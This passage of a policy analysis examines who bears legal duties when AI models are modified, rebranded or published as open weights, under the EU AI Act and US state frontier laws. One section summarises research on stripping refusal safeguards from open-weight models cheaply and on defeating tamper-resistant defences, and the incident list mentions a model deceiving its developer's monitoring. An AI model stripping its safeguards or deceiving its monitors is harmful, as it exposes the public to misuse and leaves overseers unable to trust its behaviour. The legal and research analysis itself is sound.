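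The effect of later training also depends partly on the earlier training. Cursor's *A technical report on Composer 2* (Rush) reports that a model with better basic knowledge before reinforcement learning performed better after it. This is the best technical argument for inherited compute. Two companies that each use 4 × 10^25 operations can end up with very different models if one starts from a much stronger base.

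A large training run is good evidence that a modifier has changed a model substantially, but a small run is only weak evidence that the changes were minor. Williams and colleagues point out that a modifier can increase risk either by improving a model's abilities or by weakening its safeguards, and they cite research showing that both can take little compute. Scaffolding can improve abilities without any training, and removing a published model's safeguards takes so little compute that it falls below every threshold discussed here.

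Cursor's position is becoming simpler. Cursor (2026) announced that SpaceX completed its purchase of the company in August 2026, and *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that the product became Grok Build in November. In May, Cursor said that it was training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceX's AI division, using ten times as much total compute. If Composer 2.5 took more than 10^25 operations, the new model will pass the threshold without any dispute over whether to count an outside developer's compute.

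## When the European Union treats a modifier or integrator as the provider

Under the US state laws, it is unclear whether Tuner must count the operations that Lab used to train the original model. The European Commission avoids this problem by comparing the two companies' training runs. Tuner generally becomes a provider if it used more than a third as much compute as Lab. This test comes from Commission guidelines, not the AI Act itself. It covers only models, while Article 25 has separate rules for companies that rebrand or change high-risk AI systems.

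### Who is a provider

Article 3(3) of the AI Act defines the provider of a general-purpose model as a person or body that develops the model, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name or trademark. The definition covers free and paid models, and providers based anywhere in the world. Placing a model on the market means making it available in the EU for the first time in the course of a commercial activity.

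The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) list ways a company can place a model on the market, including through a paid interface, a download, a cloud service, a chatbot or a copy on a customer's own computers. Internal use can also count if the company needs the model to provide a service to others or if its use affects the rights of people in the EU. Under the guidelines, a company that hires a contractor to develop a model and then releases it is the provider, and the contractor is not. A developer that uploads its model to someone else's website remains the provider.

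The EU rules start at much lower levels of compute than the American ones. The Commission generally treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate text, speech, images or video. A model that can only transcribe speech would not qualify, however much compute its training used. Above 10^25 operations, the Act presumes that a model has the capabilities of the most advanced models and therefore poses "systemic risk".

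A provider must document its model for the AI Office (the part of the Commission that supervises these rules) and for companies that build on the model. Open-source models are exempt from this requirement if they meet certain conditions and do not pose systemic risk. Every provider must adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. The provider of a systemic-risk model must also notify the Commission, test the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

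### Selling and rebranding a model

The Act has no equivalent of New York's transfer clause. Suppose Lab offers its model in the EU, then sells all its rights to Buyer, which relaunches the model under its own name. Buyer has not developed the model or "had it developed", a phrase that most naturally describes ordering a new model rather than buying a finished one. The relaunch is also not the first time the model has been available in the EU. Read literally, the definition leaves Lab as the provider. Lab would have to keep the documentation up to date and, for a systemic-risk model, keep assessing the risks, although Buyer now holds the weights.

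The result is probably similar if Lab has never released the model and sells it to a European buyer. Under the guidelines, a developer places its model on the EU market when it first supplies it to another company there. The sale could therefore make Lab the provider, although Lab could object that it never put its own name on the model.

Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, argue that a company that puts its own name on a general-purpose model should become its provider. Article 25 already has this rule for high-risk systems, and they would apply it to models by analogy. They reason that a company that puts its name on a product invites customers to trust the product because of that name, so it should accept the legal duties too. In their example, a firm called Prompt Company gives its employees a tool based on GPT-4. The firm would become the model's provider if it called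 the tool PromptCompany-GPT, but not if it chose a name that doesn't identify the firm, such as UnicornGPT.

*General-purpose AI models*, a guide by the law firm CMS, instead treats a company that offers a lightly modified model under its own brand as the provider of an AI system, while the original developer remains the provider of the model. This is closer to the Act, because Article 3(3) requires development as well as marketing under one's own name, and the legislature wrote the rebranding rule only for high-risk systems. Hacker and Holweg's exception for invented names is also hard to reconcile with the definition, since a name like UnicornGPT could itself be a trademark. Their proposal would help most after an outright sale, when the original developer may no longer be able to carry out a provider's duties.

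### Article 25 and high-risk systems

A model becomes part of an AI system when someone adds other components, such as a user interface. The Act classes some systems as high-risk because of what people use them for, including recruitment, credit scoring and sorting emergency patients by urgency. Under Article 25, a company becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it does any of the following:

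- puts its name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market
- substantially modifies such a system, and the system remains high-risk
- changes the intended purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk.

A modification is substantial if the original provider did not plan for it in its initial assessment and it either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or changes the system's intended purpose. The amount of compute does not matter. Hacker and Holweg think a company whose human resources department runs a few job candidates through ChatGPT immediately becomes the provider of a high-risk system, even if a person checks the results. The company has not changed any weights, and OpenAI remains the provider of the model.

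Article 25 is also clearer than the model rules about the original provider. Once the new provider takes over, the original one is no longer the provider of that system, but it must generally cooperate and share information. It can avoid having to hand over documentation by clearly stating that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the think tank CERRE, points out that suppliers outside the high-risk areas may still end up supporting customers within them.

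The law firm Freshfields notes that the rule on substantial modification does not apply directly to general-purpose models, though it suggests that a minor technical change should not be enough to make someone a provider. But the definition cannot simply be carried over, because a general-purpose model has no single intended purpose to change.

### The one-third test

One of the Act's recitals mentions that developers may modify or fine-tune general-purpose models "into new models". Recitals explain a law but do not create duties by themselves. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) cites this recital together with Article 3(3) as support for treating someone who markets a modified model as its provider. But the Act does not specify how much the model has to change.

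The European Commission's basic principle is that a modifier becomes the provider of the modified model only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission took the idea from its general guide to EU product rules, under which a product may count as new after important changes to its performance, purpose or type.

The guidelines then give an indicative test, which is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. If Lab used *B* operations and Tuner used *M*, Tuner meets the test when *M* is greater than *B*/3, or equivalently when Tuner used more than a quarter of the combined compute.

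The Commission chose a relative figure because training on the same data takes more compute for a large model than for a small one. If Tuner retrains all the weights of Lab's model, the two runs differ only in the amount of data, so Tuner exceeds the threshold if it uses more than a third as much data as Lab did. For a model that Lab trained on 33 trillion tokens, Tuner would need more than 11 trillion, far more than an ordinary fine-tuning run uses.

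The Commission gives several reasons for treating such a modifier as a provider. A change of that size matters to regulators and to companies that build on the model. It probably involves a lot of new data, which may include copyrighted works. And if the original model posed systemic risk, its developer could not reasonably have foreseen how that much additional training would change the risk.

The Commission accepts that few modifications currently pass the test, but it expects more to as modifiers use more compute. If a coding model is general enough to count, Cursor's Composer 2.5 probably passes already, because Cursor used about 5.7 times as much compute as the original developer.

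For systemic-risk models, training compute includes the operations used to generate private synthetic training data. If a company generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, it must count the compute used to generate all 100. It can leave out compute used for safety tests, failed experiments and training the teacher model in distillation. Estimates may be wrong by up to 30%.

When a customer fine-tunes a model through Lab's service, it may be unclear whether the customer or Lab made the modification. The guidelines suggest looking at who controls the weights. If Lab keeps them, the modification may count as Lab's own. Further training by the original provider, or on its behalf, does not create a new model, however much compute it takes.

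### When the modifier does not know the original compute

Tuner may not know how much compute Lab used. If Tuner cannot be expected to know the figure and cannot estimate it either, the Commission replaces it with one of two fixed values:

- If the original is a systemic-risk model, the line is a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations.
- For any other general-purpose model, the line is a third of 10^23, or about 3.3 × 10^22 operations.

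A lower value of 3.3 × 10^21 is out of date because it is based on the 10^22 threshold for a general-purpose model in the Commission's consultation draft. The final guidelines raised that threshold to 10^23.

The Act does not require Lab to give Tuner the actual compute figure. According to the European Commission's questions and answers on the guidelines, the documentation that providers prepare for the authorities covers computational resources. The documentation for companies that build on the model covers its intended tasks, technical specifications and training data, but the Commission does not mention compute there. Tuner may therefore need to ask for the figure in its contract.

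### What the new provider has to do

When a modifier becomes a provider, its technical documentation has to cover only the modification, not Lab's work. Its copyright policy and training summary have to cover only the data it used for the modification. If it is based outside the EU, it must also appoint a representative in the EU.

This limit is much less helpful to a company that modifies a systemic-risk model. If the company becomes a provider, the guidelines presume that its version also poses systemic risk. It must notify the Commission within two weeks and comply with the duties on testing, risk reduction, incident reporting and cybersecurity. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) gives the same interpretation of the guidelines.

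These safety duties will probably require the modifier to assess the whole modified model, though it may be able to use the original developer's test results if it can get them. The guidelines limit only the documentation and copyright duties to the modification. Limiting the safety duties in the same way would make little sense, because a company cannot find out whether its version helps people build weapons by examining the new training data alone. The danger may come from abilities that the model already had. A modifier could still argue that the limit covers the safety duties, since the recital behind it refers generally to the "obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models", and the Commission's questions and answers describe modifiers' duties as documenting the modification.

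The modifier can also argue to the Commission that its version does not pose systemic risk, for example because further training has removed many of the model's abilities. The duties continue to apply while the Commission considers the argument.

### The test applied to Lab and Tuner

In case (a) from the discussion of American law, Lab used 3 × 10^26 operations and Tuner added 10^24. The threshold for Tuner to become a provider is 10^26 operations, and Tuner used 1% of that. Tuner would also be below the threshold that would apply if it did not know Lab's compute.

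In case (b), Lab used 8 × 10^25 operations and Tuner added 4 × 10^25, which is half the original amount. Tuner is therefore a provider under the test, and it also has the systemic-risk duties because Lab's model was above 10^25. In the EU, Lab is responsible for the original model and Tuner for its own version. In California and New York, probably neither company would be a frontier developer.

The fixed values can give a strange result, because the same modification to the same model can be treated differently depending on what the modifier knows. Suppose Lab's model again took 3 × 10^26 operations, and Tuner modifies it with 5 × 10^24. If Tuner knows Lab's figure, the modification is far below the threshold of 10^26. If Tuner neither knows the figure nor can estimate it, the threshold drops to 3.3 × 10^24 and Tuner becomes the provider of a systemic-risk model.

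| Original compute | Modification | Share of original | If Tuner knows the original compute | If Tuner cannot know or estimate it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10^26 (case a) | 10^24 | 0.33% | Not a provider | Not a provider |
| 8 × 10^25 (case b) | 4 × 10^25 | 50% | Provider, with systemic-risk duties | Provider, with systemic-risk duties |
| 3 × 10^26 | 5 × 10^24 | 1.7% | Not a provider | Provider, with systemic-risk duties |

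Tuner can often avoid this result with a rough estimate showing that Lab used at least three times as much compute as Tuner did. If Tuner's modification took 5 × 10^24 operations, it must show that the original model took at least 1.5 × 10^25. Public information about the model's size and training data may be enough. Lab also has a commercial reason to disclose the figure if it wants customers to fine-tune its model.

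The final guidelines leave a gap for models that start just below the systemic-risk threshold. If Lab trains a model with 8 × 10^24 operations and Tuner adds 2.5 × 10^24, the total is 1.05 × 10^25, because a model's total includes the compute used to train any weights it started from. That is enough for the presumption of systemic risk. But Tuner used only 31% of Lab's compute, so the test does not make it a provider. Hacker and Holweg describe how the consultation draft covered this case: it also made a modifier the provider if its work took the combined total past 10^25 for the first time. The final text has no such rule, though the Commission could still argue that crossing the threshold is a significant change in systemic risk.

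### When an integrator becomes the provider of a model

An integrator builds someone else's model into an AI system and may or may not change the model. The integrator is normally the provider of the system only. If Lab supplies its model to an integrator in the EU, Lab is the provider of the model.

Lab is usually the provider even when it supplies the model outside the EU. Suppose an American company builds an office assistant on Lab's model and later launches it in France. The guidelines treat the model as having entered the EU market along with the assistant, and Lab is the model's provider even if it had no part in the launch.

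Lab can avoid this by excluding the EU market "in a clear and unequivocal way". The exclusion must cover distribution and use of the model in the EU, including its use in systems intended for the EU market. If the integrator launches its assistant in France anyway, the integrator becomes the provider of the model. The guidelines do not specify the form of the exclusion, but an express ban in the contract is safest. A vague statement that Lab does not currently support European customers would probably not be enough.

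The integrator is then worse off than most modifiers, because the rule that limits a modifier's paperwork to its own changes does not help a company that has changed nothing. The integrator would have to document how Lab trained the model and summarise training data it has never seen. If the model poses systemic risk, the integrator would also have to assess and reduce that risk. It may be unable to do any of this without Lab's help, and Lab has little reason to help because the launch probably breached their contract.

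This rule is the closest thing in the EU to New York's old transfer clause, because a contract between two companies can change which of them has the duties. For example, a developer could sell all its rights to an American buyer under a contract that bans EU use. If the buyer later put the model into a product for European customers, the guidelines would make the buyer responsible. But the rule fits poorly with the Act's definition of a provider, since the integrator has neither developed the model nor had it developed. The guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice could decide that the Commission has gone further than the Act allows.

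### Criticism of the compute test

Orrick notes that the guidelines do not settle who is responsible for a modification that falls below the one-third compute threshold. Hacker and Holweg describe a company that fine-tunes a systemic-risk model on hate speech. This could make the model much more dangerous but use so little compute that the company would not count as a provider, and the original developer might never learn of the change. Article 25 would not apply either, because the resulting chatbot would not be a high-risk system.

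They also cite research on "emergent misalignment", in which a small amount of fine-tuning changes a model's behaviour in unexpected and harmful ways. Some changes use no training compute, such as giving a model new instructions or connecting it to a collection of documents. *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act*, from artificialintelligenceact.eu, likewise warns that the test may miss changes that substantially affect a model's behaviour and risks. CERRE's *AI Act and Tech Neutrality* (2025) predicts that compute will become a worse guide to risk as distillation and fine-tuning improve.

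In their response to the consultation draft, Hacker and Holweg propose keeping the one-third compute test and adding "consequence scanning", a structured check of what could go wrong. A company would become a provider if it met the one-third threshold or if the scan found a major risk. Connecting a model to ordinary company files would not normally be enough, but connecting it to a nuclear regulator's files might be. The company would have the systemic-risk duties only if the change affected systemic risk. This approach would cover the hate-speech model, but every modifier would have to do a scan and decide for itself whether the findings were serious enough to bring it under the law.

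*A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025) proposes measuring the change in behaviour directly. The study was written for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service, but does not represent the Commission's position. The preferred method scores both versions of a model in four broad areas of ability and adds up the differences. If the original scores 4, 4, 3 and 3 and the modified version scores 4, 5, 3 and 5, the distance between them is 0 + 1 + 0 + 2 = 3. The modified version would count as a new model if this distance exceeded a chosen threshold.

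With this measure, successive changes in the same direction add up, so a regulator that always compared the latest version with the original could detect a large change that several companies had made in small steps.

The other method compares the two versions' answers to individual multiple-choice questions. It uses the probability that each version assigns to each answer, and corrects for the agreement that would occur by chance:

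agreement score = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If observed agreement is 0.8 and chance agreement is 0.5, the score is 0.6. A score of 1 means the two versions always give the same answers with complete certainty. This method is better at finding narrow changes, but its result depends heavily on the choice of questions. Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer the ability scores because general-purpose models perform a wide range of tasks.

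Ability scores may miss the changes that worry Hacker and Holweg most. Removing a model's refusals may barely change its abilities but make it much more likely to help with an attack. Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest adding measures of a model's tendencies but leave that for future work. They also do not say how much a model must change to count as new, because they consider this a policy choice.

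Compute could still serve as an easily measured proxy for changes in behaviour if experiments showed that it predicted them. Pacchiardi and colleagues propose varying the size and type of modification across several models and measuring the results. They expect different training methods to need different thresholds. They also point out that removing a skill from a model is much easier than adding one, so the same amount of compute can have very different effects.

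The European Commission (2025) says the collection of studies that includes this one informed its guidelines. The Commission nevertheless chose compute, mainly because companies can estimate it fairly easily and many of them need to check whether they are providers. It acknowledges that compute is an imperfect measure of capability and says it may use benchmarks in future, at least for deciding which models are general-purpose.

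The guidelines may already allow the Commission to act against a dangerous modification that took little compute. The one-third figure is only "indicative", and the underlying principle is that a modifier becomes a provider by significantly changing the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. A company could make such a change by removing the safeguards from a systemic-risk model with a tiny training run. However, the Commission states in its questions and answers that modifiers become providers "specifically when" they use more than a third of the original compute. A company that relied on that statement would have a good argument against a fine.

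### Developments since August 2026

The Commission can revise or withdraw the guidelines as technology and the market change. The July 2025 version appears to be the current one.

The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments adopted in 2026, made the first major changes to how the Act takes effect. It delays some requirements, simplifies duties for smaller organisations and adds restrictions on sexual deepfakes, according to ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation*. A new ban on AI systems that generate sexual deepfakes without consent or generate child sexual abuse material applies from December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* page. The amendments do not change the one-third test, but they do affect the timing of Article 25, because the duties for high-risk systems now apply from December 2027 at the earliest, as *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026) notes.

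Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also demand information, test models and order providers to withdraw them from the market. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). The requests went to leading developers and covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright (Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*).

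*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about recent safety incidents. None of these accounts mentions a company that had modified someone else's model. The newsletter also describes an open letter urging the EU to develop its own ways to check what providers report, including how much compute they use. Such checks would help enforce the one-third test, because both figures it compares normally come from the companies themselves.

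## Who remains responsible after the weights are published

A developer that publishes a model's weights keeps its legal status in the United States and the EU, although it can no longer withdraw or correct the copies. Most people who modify those copies have no duties of their own. The developer can carry out some of its duties only before release, and others only if someone tells it what has happened to a copy.

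### Publication and the transfer clause

New York's original transfer clause, worded identically in the State Senate's A print and the signed Act, moved the duties only when one person gave another "full intellectual property rights" and kept none. Open-weight release does not normally meet either condition, because the publisher keeps its rights and gives everyone who downloads the model a licence. Some open licences let users sell copies, which resembles the clause's "right to resell the model", but the publisher can still license the same model to others on different terms.

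A developer could instead give up all its rights by dedicating the model to the public domain, but nobody would then have received them. The Act counted a group acting in concert as a "person", but strangers who download the same file are not acting together. The developer would therefore have remained the large developer and kept its duties.

The current state laws reach the same result more simply, because they define a frontier developer as whoever trained the model. But the two approaches differ if Lab publishes a model and later sells all its remaining rights to Buyer. The old clause would have made Buyer responsible for a model whose public copies it could not control. Under the current laws, Lab remains the frontier developer and Buyer probably has no duties.

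### The state duties after release

A large frontier developer's safety framework must describe how the company assesses catastrophic risk and reviews its safeguards before it deploys a model. If the developer of an open-weight model finds a new danger by retesting its own copy after release, it cannot add a safeguard to the copies on other people's computers, so the review before deployment is the last one that can change which safeguards those copies have.

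The New York State Legislature's text also requires the framework to cover the security of "unreleased model weights", and California and Illinois use the same words. This duty ends for a version once the developer publishes it, but still applies to any unpublished versions, including one without safety training.

If the framework promises to suspend any model that proves dangerous, the developer cannot keep that promise for an open-weight model and risks a penalty. The framework therefore needs a separate procedure for open releases, with more of the testing done before publication. No frontier developer of any size may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models, so a publisher that knows people can easily remove a model's refusals should not cite those refusals as lasting protection.

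The developer can easily publish the transparency report on time because it already has the information it needs. The report must list the restrictions that generally apply, even if the developer can't enforce them. It must also give the public a way to contact the developer, who may first learn of a problem with someone else's copy this way. A developer that published its model before 2027 owes no New York or Illinois report for that release, since neither Act had taken effect, but it must still report incidents that happen after they do.

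Incident reporting is the hardest duty to perform for copies the developer cannot see. Publication affects each of the four kinds of critical safety incident differently:

- **Unauthorised access, modification or theft that causes death or injury.** Nobody needs authorisation to download published weights. A change that breaks the licence might still be an unauthorised modification, but under a licence that permits every change there is nothing to report.
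- **Harm from a catastrophic risk.** This remains reportable, because the definition covers risks from a developer's deployment of a model and publication is a form of deployment.
- **Loss of control that causes death or injury.** The statutes do not specify whose control matters. The publisher has already given up control of the copies, so the sensible reading is that the person running the copy must have lost it.
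- **Deception of the developer's monitoring.** This can hardly happen on a stranger's computer, which the developer does not monitor.

The reporting deadlines start only once the developer learns of an incident, and none of the laws expressly requires it to search for incidents involving other people's copies. A large developer must explain in its framework how it identifies incidents, so it needs some process for following news reports and complaints. A smaller developer doesn't need a framework and may learn very little about incidents. If either discovers an imminent danger to life, it can warn the authorities within 24 hours, but it cannot turn those copies off.

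| Duty | What the developer can still do | What it can no longer do |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Retest its own copy and change future releases | Repair or withdraw other people's copies |
| Security of weights | Protect unpublished versions | Keep the published version secret |
| Transparency report | Publish one for each version it releases | Describe versions it does not know about |
| Incident report | Report what it learns from users, researchers or the press | Check how people use the copies |

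The Illinois General Assembly's rule requires developers to keep audit reports until five years after deployment ends, and publishing the weights also makes it unclear when that period begins. It begins when the developer takes down its files if deployment means only the developer's own offering of the model, but it may never begin if deployment includes copies that others still offer. Storing a report costs little, so a cautious developer will keep it.

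### Following an altered copy

Suppose a company called Lab trains a model with 3 × 10^26 operations and publishes the weights. A small firm with $20 million in revenue fine-tunes a copy on legal documents, using 10^22 operations, and publishes its version. An anonymous user modifies that version so that it no longer refuses requests, then uploads the result to a hosting platform. Another company, Gateway, downloads this modified model and sells access to it.

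The small firm is probably not a frontier developer, because the state laws, on the better reading, count only the firm's own compute. If Lab's compute also counted, the firm would have to produce a transparency report and incident reports, but its revenue is too low for the main penalties to apply.

The anonymous user faces even less legal risk. An individual can be a frontier developer, but this person used very little compute, and the state would first have to identify them. Lab probably owes no transparency report on this version either, because Lab does not deploy it.

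A platform that hosts the published weights makes the model available for copying, which fits the statutory definition of "deploy". But the duties attached to deployment apply only to frontier developers, so a platform that has never trained a frontier model has none of those duties. New York could try to use its daily fine for "any person" who deploys a "large frontier model" without a current disclosure. If that fine applied to anyone other than large frontier developers, every platform and business running a published copy in New York might have to file a statement, which is a good reason for a court to read the provision narrowly.

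Gateway is the company most likely to notice an incident because it has the logs, and it can stop serving the model immediately. If it has never trained a frontier model, it has no duty to report the incident or withdraw the model.

The answer changes if Gateway has also trained a frontier model of its own, as some large cloud companies have. The transparency rule applies when "a frontier developer" deploys a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model, whether or not that developer trained or modified it. Read literally, the rule requires Gateway to publish a report on the anonymous user's version if removing the refusals was a substantial modification. But the incident rule covers only a developer's own frontier models, and Gateway merely has permission to use this one.

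| Party | State duties for the altered copy | EU duties as provider of the altered model |
|---|---|---|
| Lab | Probably no new transparency report; perhaps incident reports if it learns of an incident | Unclear; Lab remains provider of the original |
| Small firm | Probably none | None under the one-third test |
| Anonymous user | Probably none | None under the one-third test |
| Hosting platform | None, unless it is itself a frontier developer | None for hosting alone |
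| Gateway | None, unless it is itself a frontier developer | Probably none, though it may be the provider of an AI system |

### The EU's open-source exemption

The EU's AI Act reduces the duties of some open-source providers. According to the European Commission, these providers do not have to prepare technical documentation for the authorities or separate documentation for companies that build on the model. Those outside the EU do not have to appoint a representative there. All of these providers must still adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content.

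To qualify for the open-source exemption, the provider must release the model under a free and open-source licence that allows people to access, use, change and distribute it. The provider must also publish the model's weights, architecture and information on how to use it. It may not charge for the model, and the model must not pose systemic risk. Under the Commission's guidelines, a licence does not qualify if it allows only research or requires companies with many users to obtain separate permission.

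The published material partly replaces the documentation that exempt developers do not have to provide. A company that wants to know how a model works can download and test it. But the weights do not show which books or songs the developer used in training, so the copyright policy and training summary are still necessary.

A model that poses systemic risk loses the whole exemption, so its provider has all the systemic-risk duties. This is mainly because publishing the model makes that risk harder to control. According to one of the Act's recitals, compliance measures may be harder to implement after an open-source release. The provider can test the model before publication, but an order to withdraw it would affect only copies that the provider or others within the Commission's reach still offer.

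The European Commission justifies the exemption by open models' contribution to research and innovation. The exemption excludes paid models because a developer that charges for its model offers less of that benefit and has income to pay for the documentation. The exclusion also stops a company from calling an ordinary commercial product open-source to avoid the documentation requirements.

The exemption mostly helps developers of models trained with between 10^23 and 10^25 operations, because the Act presumes that models above that range pose systemic risk. Every model that meets the American threshold is well above 10^25, so its developer cannot use the exemption without persuading the Commission that the model does not pose systemic risk.

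### How easily people can remove safeguards

Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but this training changes only the weights, which anyone with a copy can change again. In *Badllama 3* (2024), Volkov removed the refusal training from Meta's Llama 3 in one minute for the version with 8 billion weights and in 30 minutes for the version with 70 billion. Both experiments used a single graphics processor, so the computing probably cost a few dollars at most.

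Much larger models cost more to alter. In its November 2026 report on Chinese models, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) says that stripping the safeguards from Zhipu's newest model costs a few thousand dollars of compute. The chairmen give this figure without describing an experiment, but even $5,000 would be a small expense for a criminal group.

A developer can make the same kind of modification itself before it publishes the weights. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues did this for OpenAI in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025). They trained OpenAI's gpt-oss model to stop refusing, which brought its refusal rate close to zero, then to perform as well as possible in biology and cybersecurity. The modified model still scored below o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its "High" risk level, but it was slightly better than other open models in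 biology. OpenAI used these results in deciding to release gpt-oss.

This kind of test gives a publisher good evidence of what a well-resourced modifier could do with the model at the time of release. It is less informative about later years, when modifiers have better training methods and can connect the model to better tools. The comparison with other open models also goes out of date. In September 2026, an American developer found that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete cyber exploits (working attacks on software flaws) without human help. The House chairmen report that its ability was comparable to that of Mythos Preview, an American model that had been considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier.

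Researchers have also tried to make safeguards harder to remove. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), Tamirisa and colleagues trained models so that their safeguards survived hundreds of steps of hostile fine-tuning, each step being one round of adjustments to the weights. Qi, Wei and colleagues then tested this and another defence in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, and found that small changes to the test could defeat safeguards that had looked durable. A developer that reports one successful test has therefore shown only that its model resisted that particular attack.

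O'Brien, Casper and colleagues had more success in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by removing documents related to biological threats before training. They trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on the filtered data. The filtering used less than 1% of the total training compute. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, more than ten times as much as the earlier defences withstood. Their other abilities did not noticeably decline.

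But the filtered models could still use dangerous information when someone supplied it alongside a question, for example through a search tool. They were also far smaller than frontier models. Filtering is harder to apply to cyberattacks, because finding flaws in software draws on the same skills as writing and repairing it.

These experiments also show that compute thresholds are poorly suited to detecting safeguard removal. The longest attack on the filtered models took about 1.2 × 10^19 operations, estimated by the usual rule of thumb. That is less than a two-thousandth of the lowest fixed threshold in the EU's test for modifiers, and about a ten-millionth of the American threshold.

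### Finding the copies and their parents

A publisher trying to track its model would face a very large number of altered versions. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg studied 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, the main platform for sharing models. They used the models' descriptions to build family trees linking fine-tuned versions to their parents. Some trees were very large and spanned many generations.

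The trees rely on uploaders to name the parent model, but uploaders can leave that field blank, and private copies cannot be counted this way. Laufer and colleagues found that descriptions became shorter in later generations and relied more on templates and automatically generated text. Licences tended to become more permissive, often in violation of the parent model's terms. A company that downloads a model several generations later may therefore find no mention of the restrictions that the original developer listed in its transparency report.

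Commercial products can also hide a model's origin. Cursor's maker, Anysphere, sold Composer 2 under its own name, and the public learned that it used a Moonshot model only after an independent developer identified the model, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). The House chairmen propose an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product and their origins. This would help buyers of ordinary commercial software, but an anonymous uploader who wants to hide a model's origin would leave the list blank or falsify it.

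Investigators can sometimes identify a modified model's parent without the modifier's help. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025), test whether two models' answers are more alike than those of unrelated models. The test requires only the ability to send questions to the models, not a copy of their weights. They tried it on more than 600 models with between 30 million and 4 billion weights. When the test identified a model as a derivative, it was right 90–95% of the time, and it found 80–90% of the actual derivatives.

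These figures would not necessarily hold in a search of a whole platform, where most models are unrelated to the one under investigation. Suppose an investigator checks 100,000 models, of which 1,000 are derived from Lab's model. A test that flags 85% of the derivatives and 1% of the others would flag 850 derivatives and 990 unrelated models, so fewer than half of the flagged models would be derived from Lab's. A regulator could use such a test to choose which models to examine more closely, but it should not impose a penalty based on that result alone.

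Frontier models are also far larger than those in the experiment, and a modifier who knew about the test could try to defeat it. Even a perfect result would show only that an altered copy came from Lab's model. Applying a law on modifiers would also require identifying the person who altered the copy.

### Chinese models in American companies

A law that makes the publisher responsible is hardest to apply when the developer is foreign. In April 2026, two House committees began investigating American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. Their Republican chairmen, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, released the results on 20 November, according to the House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026). The chairmen want American companies to stop depending on these models, and some of their claims about Beijing's intentions are contested political judgements. Their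 information about how companies use the models is more reliable, because it comes from the companies' own documents and briefings.

IANS reports that Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States. The models handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and summarise roughly 250,000 customer support cases and calls. The delivery company DoorDash had approved and deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost at least $5,000 to run. It estimated that replacing one of them would take six months, but that it could stop most of its other uses almost immediately.

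As written, the American state laws can apply to the Chinese developers. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* notes that the three laws cover any developer whose models are accessible to users in those states, wherever the developer is based. New York's Act applies to frontier models that are "developed, deployed, or operating" at least partly in the state. A copy running on a server in New York would meet that test even if the Chinese developer had never dealt with anyone there.

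But a model must first pass the compute threshold, and Crowell & Moring count only a handful that do. Moonshot's Kimi K2, the 2025 predecessor of the model in Cursor's product, uses about 32 billion of its weights for each token and was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens. The rule of thumb gives about 3 × 10^24 operations, only 3% of the American threshold of 10^26. Newer models may have used much more, but a model can be dangerous without reaching the threshold. In SB 53's findings, the California Legislature acknowledged that models "behind the frontier" may pose significant risks in the future and that further legislation may be needed.

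Another limit of the state laws is that most bank breaches cause too little damage to count as a catastrophic risk, even when the model meets the compute threshold. In late September and early October 2026, for example, intruders breached several of South Korea's largest banks. According to public accounts cited by the House Homeland Security Committee, the attacker used a Chinese-made security testing tool that ran on a DeepSeek model.

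Enforcement would be difficult even for a model that clearly met the definition. An American court needs a sufficient connection between the developer and the state, and it is unclear whether posting a file that residents can download is enough. The state would then have to collect the penalty. Airbnb and DoorDash told the committees that they had no commercial agreement with any Chinese model developer and had paid none. There may therefore be no American payments to seize or contract for a court to suspend.

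The EU exempts foreign developers of open-source models from appointing a local representative, so the authorities lose a local contact for them. However, some developers may lose the exemption. The House chairmen report that new Chinese licences require certain large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and such a licence would probably not qualify for the exemption under the Commission's guidelines.

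China's government may eventually restrict open releases. Webster argues in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that Beijing has not decided how to balance openness with control. President Xi Jinping called for both in July 2026. A ban on future releases would leave existing copies in use, including those on Airbnb's servers.

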